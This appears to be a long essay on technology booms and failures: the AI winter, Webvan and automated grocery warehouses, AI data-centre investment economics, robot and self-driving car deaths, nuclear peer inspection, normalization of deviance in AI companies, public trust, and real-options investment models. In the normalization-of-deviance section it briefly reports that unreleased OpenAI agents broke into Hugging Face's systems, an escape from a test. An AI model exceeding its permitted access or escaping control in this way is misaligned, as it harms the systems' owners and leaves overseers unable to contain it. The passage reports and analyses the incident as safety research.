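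In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language needed only faster computers to be ready for large-scale military use, and they chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Speech recognition made good progress, but DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987.

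Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, cut its AI funding heavily. He thought the agency should act like a surfer, who waits for a good wave and then rides it, and he did not believe that AI was the next wave. According to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, the initiative's new spending on AI ended in 1988. In *ARPA and SCI*, a reviewer of the programme's history suggests that many of the initiative's goals were premature.

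The journalist Harvey Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been sold by the end of 1993. That total overstates the collapse, because a sale can be a good result for a start-up's investors. But a sale could also prevent others from learning from a company's experience. According to the Computer History Museum transcript, Peter Hart of Syntelligence, which sold expert systems to lenders and insurers, said that the company's experience never got back to the universities after the sale.

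Interest in AI stayed low for a long time. By 2010 the term appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

These measures exaggerate the decline in research. Counting a phrase in books misses work that went on under another name. In the 1990s, companies that automated decisions with rules called the work "business logic". Researchers on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) preferred the term "machine learning", partly because AI had a bad reputation. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR began selling machines that used neural networks from Bell Labs to read handwritten cheques. The conferences of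 the mid-1980s also resembled trade shows, so some of the people who stopped attending were probably salesmen and recruiters.

The AI winter affected universities much less than companies. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student. In South Korea, AI funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. But American grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most.

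The drop in funding probably did not delay today's AI by much. During the boom, the leading textbooks had ignored or dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, so more years of generous funding would mostly have paid for more rule-based systems. Neural networks also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1990. Some of the DARPA money that seemed wasted proved useful, because the vehicle research it funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later driverless cars.

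### Online groceries after Webvan

Former Webvan staff took its most direct lessons to later companies. One of them, Mick Mountz, founded the robot company Kiva. Amazon later bought Kiva and stopped selling its robots to other retailers. Quiet Logistics, a warehouse operator that had relied on them, then developed its own robots and spun them off as Locus Robotics. Several competitors followed, and they also sold robots that a warehouse could add a few at a time.

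Doug Herrington, Webvan's former marketing chief, led Amazon's grocery service, which began delivering in Seattle in 2007. Amazon offered it only in Seattle for almost six years before trying Los Angeles, whereas Webvan had leased sites in several new cities within its first year. In 2017, Amazon bought Whole Foods, which had more than 460 shops.

Established supermarkets had already drawn a simpler lesson. Just after the bankruptcy, Hunt reported in the British trade magazine The Grocer that the smarter chains were filling online orders from their shops, as Tesco did. Instacart, which started in 2012, extended the idea by sending its shoppers into other companies' supermarkets, so its costs rise and fall with its orders. It also earns money by selling advertising to food brands.

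Michael Moritz of the venture capital firm Sequoia had sat on Webvan's board, yet he led Sequoia's investment in Instacart in 2013. He evidently still thought home delivery could work, and Instacart avoided the fixed costs that had ruined Webvan. But investors as a group did not learn to be careful about price. They valued Instacart at $39 billion in 2021, and it went public two years later at about a quarter of that. They valued Getir, a Turkish company that promised groceries within minutes from small local warehouses, at nearly $12 billion in 2022, and in 2024 it withdrew from every country except Turkey.

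Automated grocery warehouses also came back. Ocado, a British online supermarket, ran mostly from a single large warehouse for its first ten years and did not report an annual profit until 2014. In the first half of 2026 its retail business took 554,000 orders a week, 12.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026). That is about 79,000 a day, enough to fill ten of the warehouses Webvan planned. Evidently a patient company could make the idea work, at least in a small, densely populated country.

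Ocado also sells its technology to other grocers. In 2018 Kroger, the largest American supermarket chain, agreed to build automated centers with it and spoke of opening 20. Kroger had opened eight by November 2025, when it announced that it would close three, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, according to Newsday. It recorded a charge of about $2.6 billion for the three sites and its wider automated network, according to Chain Store Age. The charge was about three times Webvan's total losses.

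Kroger, America's largest grocer, had the millions of regular customers that Webvan lacked, but they did not always live near its automated warehouses. In Florida it had almost no supermarkets and tried to win customers by delivery alone, as Webvan had. Kroger's chairman, Ronald Sargent, told investors that the warehouses had taken capital away from opening stores, according to Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*. The $350 million in the title was a payment to Ocado. Kroger turned instead to delivery partners (Mistry, in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*), which moved it closer to Instacart's method.

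Kroger (2025) expected the changes to improve its online profits by about $400 million in 2026. The results so far are consistent with that but do not prove it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Kroger cuts sales outlook as online growth helps support earnings*, reports that Kroger cut its sales forecast in September 2026 but kept its profit target, helped by online growth. In December, Kroger (2026) raised its profit forecast.

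Ocado's investors have begun to doubt that its technology business will earn the promised returns, according to Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (2026). Ocado's newest contract directly addresses the problem of unused capacity at Webvan, whose Oakland warehouse never reached a third of its capacity. In July 2026 Ocado Group (2026) announced a center for a European retailer, which will move its existing online orders there, so the machines should start at just over half of capacity.

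The people who lived through Webvan's failure learned a good deal from it, but some later investors and managers repeated some of its mistakes. People drew a cruder lesson from the AI winter, becoming wary of the name "artificial intelligence" while useful work in the field continued under other names.

### The AI data-center build-out

Companies are now investing far more in AI than they did in the 1980s, and this time most of the money is private. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

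Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American AI investment between 2025 and 2032. That would average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications during their booms. It would also be nearly 50 percent above the current share, so the projection depends on spending that companies have not yet committed. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, cautions in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that announced plans cover several years and sometimes count the same money twice. Like Webvan's contract for 26 warehouses, these plans can also shrink before construction begins.

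Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which do most of the spending, invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to invest over $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They therefore rely increasingly on leases, joint ventures and private loans. Webvan's shareholders bore most of its losses, but some of the risk of the current spending has passed to lenders. These lenders depend on a few large tenants and may find it hard to see how much other lenders have lent.

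### What an unused data center would lose

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-center campus drawing 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion. Suppose its customers arrive two years late, the computing equipment lasts five years, and everything else lasts 25. If value falls evenly over those years, the owner loses the following amounts while the campus stands idle.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Assumed life | Value lost in two idle years |
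|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 5 years | $2.2 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | $2.2 billion | 25 years | $0.18 billion |
| Power supply | $0.4 billion | 25 years | $0.03 billion |

The delay destroys about 30 percent of the investment. The loss would have been 8 percent if all $8.2 billion had gone into assets that last 25 years.

The five-year life is roughly what the large companies use in their accounts. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry think it is too long. Chips rarely wear out that fast, but newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and many sites cannot get more power. If new chips do three times the work with the same power, a site that keeps its old ones produces only a third of what it could.

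Railways and optical fiber age differently from AI chips. Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt, but the cables stayed in the ground and later owners used them cheaply. Better equipment at each end could make an old cable carry more data. Better software can make an old AI chip more useful, but newer hardware can't upgrade it in the same way.

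Running a campus at half capacity would save very little. On the assumptions above, the campus loses about $1.2 billion in value each year, and electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour adds about $105 million at full power. Halving its use would save perhaps $50 million a year, or 4 percent of the total. As at Oakland, the owner pays nearly the whole cost regardless of demand.

A bust might do less damage to the economy as a whole than the size of the spending suggests. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and a $100 imported chip adds $100 to investment but also $100 to imports, which economists subtract when they calculate GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment lifted demand strongly in 2025 but added less to GDP growth.

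Furman's 2026 simulation, which allows for imports and changes in interest rates, finds that the AI build-out raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices. If both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. These effects are smaller than people often assume when they read Furman's earlier calculation as proof that AI was holding up the economy. That calculation left out data centers and information technology and put American growth in the first half of 2025 at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent, as reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

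Bivens estimates a similar effect from share prices alone. If they fell from 40 times company earnings to 30, households would be about $10 trillion poorer and might spend $200 billion less a year, or roughly 0.65 percent of GDP. But estimates based on spending and share prices can miss losses that spread between lenders, and Van Nieuwerburgh's account of hidden debts makes those losses the more worrying risk.

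The boom may also have costs that appear only if the bet fails. In the year to autumn 2026, spending on building American factories fell 22 percent and spending on building warehouses fell 13 percent, adjusted for construction costs. Furman notes that the boom's extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages other building, though he does not attribute the whole decline to AI. Kroger's chairman made the same complaint about his own company, on a smaller scale.

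### Why falling prices cut both ways

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If a company's price for the same quality of work falls to a thirteenth, its revenue drops 23 percent if customers use ten times as much and rises 54 percent if they use 20 times as much. The build-out is therefore profitable only if use grows extremely fast or customers keep moving to better, more expensive models.

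Customers often switch to better products, so what they pay falls more slowly than the price of last year's quality. Lower prices also make new uses worthwhile, as cheaper electric power did in factories. But low prices alone don't always lead to new uses, as the sellers of expert-system shells found.

The same progress both helps and hurts the owner of an old data center. Part of the fall in cost comes from better models and software, which let an existing chip do more work and so extend its life. But a given amount of work then needs fewer chips, and the owner must compete with newer sites that can charge less. If spending held steady at $840 billion a year, companies would eventually need nearly that much annual revenue just to replace what wears out, before paying for electricity or making a profit. Some of that revenue could come from search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing,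 which also use data centers.

If demand fell short, someone would buy the bankrupt sites cheaply, as happened with fiber, but the cheap computing would last only a few years. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that access to reliable power and suitable sites has become as important to AI's growth as advances in chips and models, so later buyers might want the grid connections most.

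## What the failures did to safety practice and public trust

The commercial collapses did little to make the industries involved more careful about safety. Webvan's former managers learned to add warehouses gradually, but nothing suggests that its bankruptcy, the expert-system slump or the confusion at Hamtramck led to a new safety rule. Owners can keep the reasons for a purely financial loss to themselves, but when a machine hurts somebody, the company has to answer questions from coroners, courts and government agencies, some of which publish what they find. Even then, an injury has usually changed the company responsible much more than its competitors.

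### Robert Williams and the robot standard

In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, entered an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle hit him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) reports that the machine kept working and that nobody found him for half an hour. His family said the machine lacked even a warning noise. A jury deliberated for two and a half hours before ordering the machine's maker, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

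Litton settled for less and tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the machinery was locked. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Litton, partly because workers' compensation law protects employers from such claims. The case gave robot makers a strong reason to add alarms and barriers, but it gave a much weaker one to employers like Ford, which controlled who went near the machines.

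The first American safety standard for robots, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1986), appeared seven years after Williams died. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, approves standards that industries write for themselves. Williams's death may not have prompted the standard, since the federal researchers who studied robot accidents in the mid-1980s do not seem to have known about him. When a robot killed another Michigan worker in July 1984, CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* described the death as the first documented case in the country.

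That second death had a clearer effect. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes how the back of a robot pinned an experienced machine operator against a steel "safety pole", a post meant to stop the robot's arm from swinging out of control. Neither he nor his managers had recognised that the pole created a new danger. A county coroner reported the death through a federal alert scheme, and a team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) visited the factory about a month later. By December the institute had published a warning, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984).

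The robot makers' trade association had a draft standard that year, so it may have started work before the second death. Sanderson and colleagues also cite four earlier deaths in Japan and a Swedish count of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. The standard was therefore probably a response to the growing number of robots and injuries more than to any one death.

The Robotic Industries Association's safety standard, *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*, had grown from 15 pages to 75 by its 1999 edition. Ford, GM and the car workers' union sat on the committee that approved that edition, so GM eventually helped write safety rules for robots. However, compliance was voluntary, and according to the foreword, the people working around the machines were ultimately responsible for safety.

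It is hard to tell whether the standard saved lives. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, spread fairly evenly over the period, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, although many of the new robots went to other countries. Officials also began writing longer descriptions of fatal accidents in 2011, which made robot deaths easier to find, so the true number of deaths per year may have fallen. In 24 of the 41 cases, someone was maintaining the robot, and a fence offers little protection during maintenance.

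### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

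The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a cyclist. It never predicted that she would cross its path, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at its speed, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the danger. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

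The operator in the driver's seat was the last safeguard, and she was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them.

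The NTSB attributed the operator's behaviour partly to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Earlier research had found the same tendency in pilots and air traffic controllers. Test-car operators therefore need closer supervision as the software improves, but Uber had reduced its supervision of them.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months, when it restricted its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also set up a safety department that did not answer to the engineers developing the car. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

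Uber also began building a safety management system, a method airlines use to identify risks, control them and check that the controls work. According to Aurora (2021), the NTSB later rated Uber's response as exceeding what it had asked for, a rating it had given to only five other highway safety recommendations since 2010. Aurora, a rival developer, was an interested party because it had bought the unit from Uber in December 2020. Uber sold the unit before completing a programme it had expected to take until about 2024. Fortune (2020) reported that investors had been pressing Uber's chief executive for months to reconsider the project because of its cost and long time frame.

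Governments did much less. The NTSB asked Arizona to review companies' safety plans before letting them test, and found in 2019 that the state still had no such process. It also asked NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, to require every company testing driverless cars to submit a safety assessment. NHTSA (2020) replied that March, and the assessments remained voluntary, although in 2021 the agency began requiring companies to report crashes. Cruise had access to the full NTSB report, but in 2023 its cars could still drive on with a person underneath.

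### The nuclear industry's shared inspectors

American nuclear power companies did respond as an industry. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but it frightened the public. That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants.

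A nuclear company with a perfect record had good reason to care about the worst operator in the country, because another serious accident anywhere could bring tighter rules, protests and the closure of its own reactors. Federal law also required every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a large accident at any plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

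The institute sends teams, including engineers on loan from other companies, to spend weeks at a plant and grade it. It shares the grades with the heads of all member companies but not with the public, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face the others. The industry's insurer also charges well-run plants less. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, but government rules also became stricter in those years, so the institute's work accounts for only part of the drop.

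Peer pressure worked slowly when a company ignored it. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner replaced its top managers only after the government closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute therefore depended on a regulator that could shut a reactor. Unlike the makers of driverless cars and AI models, most electricity companies were also regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing one another how to run a plant better.

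Inspectors can also get used to a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to contain the cooling water. Acid deposits had been building up there for years, but plant staff had come to regard them as routine, and inspectors from the institute and the government had missed the damage.

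### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions its staff see the practice as normal. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe landing made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

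The managers' mistake was partly statistical. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but that record was compatible with a very dangerous vehicle. If one flight in 25 were fatal on average, 24 safe flights in a row would still occur about 38 percent of the time.

Similar habits preceded the smaller accidents. The operator killed in 1984 had previously entered the robot's working area while it was running, and his colleagues had seen him do it. In Tempe, Uber's operator had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road earlier in the trip without incident.

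In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies building frontier AI are prone to the same drift. They take four mechanisms from earlier research, illustrate them with three disasters, and look for each mechanism in AI development. The third disaster is the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing gave flight-control software more power while relying on a single sensor.

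| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof to those urging caution | NASA's engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe | Companies and countries compete to be first, so safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from past success | Earlier shuttles had landed safely despite worn seals | A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve |
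| Structural secrecy, in which an organisation's own divisions stop warnings from reaching the people in charge | Three Mile Island's operators dealt with minor faults informally and reported few of them | Safety researchers and the managers who approve releases work in separate teams |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety checking for the government's aviation regulator | Companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests |

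Barkett and colleagues' evidence is strongest on oversight, because companies publish their safety policies and anyone can see who enforces them. It is weaker on the other three factors. Competition and separate departments also exist in companies that never have a disaster, so finding them at an AI company reveals little about whether it will have one. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

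Barkett and colleagues also admit that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting. Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but a company that was learning from experience might rewrite its policies too. Engineers can measure a worn seal, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning or normal. AI developers are also far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the organisation stays the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify.

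Another difficulty is that "deviance" implies an established norm. NASA had written requirements for its seals, and Uber had a ban on phones. AI developers have few settled standards, so a risky practice can become normal across the industry without anyone breaking a rule. Barkett and colleagues consider this more dangerous, and they may be right, but it is a different problem from the one Vaughan described, and setting standards would do more to solve it than enforcing existing ones.

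One way to tell whether AI companies are learning or drifting is to look at what prompts them to change their safety policies. Companies that are learning would be expected to revise their policies when new evidence about safety appears, while companies that are drifting would be expected to loosen them after a competitor makes a move. The test would be hard to apply because a rival's new model is both a competitive threat and fresh evidence of what AI can do. But companies publish their revisions with dates, so researchers could at least check whether the rules have loosened over time.

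Near misses could provide better evidence. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident in which OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face's systems as proof that the danger is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI published a report on the incident rather than keeping it secret. It would show that it had learned from the incident if it now treated a similar escape as a reason to stop a test. Treating the escape as a familiar problem that its staff know how to handle would be a sign of drift.

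### How far distrust spreads, and how long it lasts

When one AI system fails, people seem to think worse of AI systems in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, such as the allocation of government benefits, made by either an AI system or a person. They then judged how likely another AI system, or another person, was to fail. Participants generalised more from one AI system to another than from one person to another, because they saw AI systems as more alike.

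Some of this generalising is reasonable, because two agencies may use copies of the same model, which share the same faults, whereas officials make their own mistakes. The participants were wrong to generalise only if the two systems had little in common. The experiments also measured judgements made soon after reading about a failure, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts.

Shared blame gives AI companies a common interest in safety, as it gave reactor owners, but it also weakens each company's own incentive. If five companies of equal size lose customers equally after one causes an accident, the company responsible bears only a fifth of the loss. Nuclear companies had the same problem, which is one reason they needed inspections and could not rely on good intentions alone.

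AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, and its surveys show how long distrust can last outside an experiment.

| When AAA asked | Share who were afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a month after Uber's crash | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| January 2021 | 54% |
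| 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| January 2024, three months after Cruise's crash | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose by ten percentage points after the Uber crash, though a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died that March, which may have contributed. Nine months later it had barely fallen. Some of the drop by 2021 may be fear turning into doubt rather than a recovery of trust, since about a third of drivers that year said they were unsure, far more than in earlier surveys.

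The Cruise crash had no visible effect on the national figures. Fear had already risen 13 points before the crash and was slightly lower afterwards, perhaps because most Americans had never seen a driverless taxi and did not follow news about a San Francisco company.

Nuclear power is the usual example of trust that returns very slowly. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, write that opposition rose steadily after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and that public opinion took more than forty years to recover. This overstates the effect of one accident, because the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and the Fukushima disaster in 2011 each gave people a new reason to worry. Gallup also found 62 percent of Americans in favor of nuclear energy in 2010, only 31 years after Three Mile Island, before support fell again. Utilities had started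 cancelling planned reactors before 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

Trust therefore returns, but the polls do not support a fixed timetable. Recovery took more than a year, and perhaps three, after Tempe. For nuclear power it took decades, and new accidents interrupted it. Successful use probably matters more than time, since a person who has taken many uneventful rides has better evidence than one who has only read about a crash. But uneventful rides can also produce the false assurance that Vaughan described, so growing public trust is weak evidence that a technology has become safer.

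AI developers start from a weaker position with the public than the nuclear industry did. Luo and colleagues cite a recent poll in which only 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively, and voters generally trusted neither major party to handle it well. A single accident cannot explain that figure, because it also reflects worries about jobs, privacy and misinformation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A serious AI accident would probably strengthen this demand for caution.

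## When waiting pays, and why rivals do not wait

A firm can gain from waiting even when nobody outside it is at risk. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and in a year will be worth either $150 million or $70 million, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a firm that builds now and earns $4 million in the first year gains about $10 million on average. If it waits a year, it builds only in the good case and gains $24 million on average, so building now is a mistake even though it is profitable.

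### How large a margin to hold out for

In the general version of this problem, the value *V* of the finished project changes unpredictably, while the cost *I* is fixed and the firm can't recover it. The firm picks a target and invests the first time *V* reaches it. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal describe the choice of target as a trade-off between the size of the net benefit, *V* − *I*, and how soon the firm gets it (*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, 1997). With a higher target, the firm gains more but waits longer, perhaps forever.

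The number *b* measures how much the delay costs. If the firm raises its target by 1 percent, the present value of each dollar it expects to receive falls by *b* percent. But the higher target also raises the net benefit, *V* − *I*, by *V* ÷ (*V* − *I*) percent. The firm should keep raising the target until the two are equal:

*V* ÷ (*V* − *I*) = *b*, which is the same as *V* = *b* ÷ (*b* − 1) × *I*

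If the value moves by random percentage changes, *b* is the solution greater than 1 of this equation:

½ × volatility² × *b* × (*b* − 1) + (interest rate − payout rate) × *b* = interest rate

Volatility is the typical size of a year's change in value. The payout rate is the project's yearly income as a share of its value, which the firm gives up while it waits. If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent, the middle term is zero. At 20 percent volatility, *b* is then 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40 percent volatility, *b* is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost.

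The table applies this to a project that costs $100 million and is worth $100 million today. Each figure is the net benefit at the target, multiplied by (100 ÷ target) to the power *b*.

| Value at which the firm invests | Worth today at 20% volatility | Worth today at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (now) | 0 | 0 |
| $150 million | $22.2 million | $28.7 million |
| $200 million | $25.0 million | $38.8 million |
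| $300 million | $22.2 million | $44.6 million |
| $373 million | $19.6 million | $45.2 million |
| $500 million | $16.0 million | $44.4 million |

Greater uncertainty makes the opportunity more valuable because the firm can invest if things go well and decline if they don't. It also makes waiting more worthwhile. In this example, the value has only a 50% chance of ever reaching $200 million, so a firm that follows the rule will never build half of such projects. Outsiders may well think it timid.

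The usual textbook rule is to invest whenever the benefits exceed the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) shows that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. But the threshold falls quickly when delay is expensive. If the project paid out 12 percent of its value a year instead of 4, *b* would be about 5.4 and the firm should invest at only 1.2 times the cost. Ford was in roughly this position in 1913, because it lost sales every month it waited for the assembly line. The threshold is also lower when an unusually high value is likely to fall back, since the firm has little reason to hold out for a higher one.

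The rule assumes that a firm learns by watching, which is reasonable for a mine whose value depends on the price of copper. But GM could not have learned by watching whether its own staff could keep 260 robots running.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

Tewari's two-date model adds a pilot to this choice. Deploying AI today costs 2 units and pays off immediately, but the installed system captures only part of any later progress. A pilot costs 0.12 units and earns nothing, but it makes the firm better at using AI. Waiting is free but doesn't improve the firm's ability to use AI. A firm that has piloted or waited sees how far AI has progressed by the second date and then deploys only if that is profitable. The table shows what each choice is worth if the quality of AI today is 1.

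| Expected quality of AI at the second date | Share of progress an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Faster progress can therefore be a reason to commit later. For a firm whose early system would capture 20 percent of the progress, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying now and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. If the early system can capture most of the progress, deploying now is better.

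These numbers favor pilots, however, because Tewari assumes that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment, at 6 percent of the cost. If the firm learned only as much from a pilot as from full deployment, the pilot would be worth −0.04 at an expected quality of 1.8, and the firm would do better to wait. At an expected quality of 2.4, the pilot would be worth 0.33 and would still be the best choice for a firm with a rigid system. So the case for piloting first is strong when AI is improving very fast, but otherwise depends on how much the firm learns from the pilot.

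Tewari represents competition as a fixed cost that the firm subtracts from the value of piloting or waiting. This makes a firm commit earlier, but it leaves out how each firm's best date to commit depends on the other's.

### How a rival erodes the value of waiting

Suppose two grocers can each buy a warehouse system whose price falls by $20 million a year, from $120 million in year 1 to $40 million in year 5, and then stays there. The first grocer to buy makes $100 million before paying for the system, whatever the year. The second makes $20 million, and if both buy in year 5, each makes $30 million.

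A grocer with no rival would wait until year 5 and make $60 million. With a rival, waiting that long is risky, because the other grocer could buy in year 4, make $40 million and leave the first with $20 million. Each therefore tries to buy just before the other, which moves the purchase up to year 3. Buying first then earns $20 million, the same as buying second, so neither gains by buying earlier. Each ends up with $20 million but would have made $30 million if both had waited.

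Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that the threat of pre-emption equalises the profits of two competing firms in this way, though the result does not extend to larger groups. They also found that both firms can wait until a late date if moving first gains them little. If buying together in year 5 made each grocer $45 million, neither would buy alone in year 4 to make $40 million. Later work on the same problem found that even a small doubt about whether the rival is able to innovate can slow the race.

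Pre-emption also weakens the investment rule. In some models with many competitors, firms invest when the value is barely above the cost, instead of waiting until it is twice the cost. If the second firm can copy the first cheaply, both may instead wait, each hoping the other will go first.

The economist Steven Grenadier used pre-emption in 1996 to explain why property developers sometimes put up more buildings while demand is falling. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* summarises his model as one in which developers weigh the option value of waiting against the advantage of being first, and rush when the advantage is larger. If a weakening market has room for only a few more buildings, an owner may build at once for fear of being left out, so overbuilding can happen even when every developer acts sensibly. Fear of rivals had a similar effect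 on Webvan's board.

Some evidence supports both parts of the theory. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When returns were one standard deviation more volatile, developers were 13 percent less likely to start building, the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices. The effect disappeared for projects with many potential competitors nearby. This pattern fits the theory, though places with many competing developers may differ in other ways too.

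### Whether being first pays

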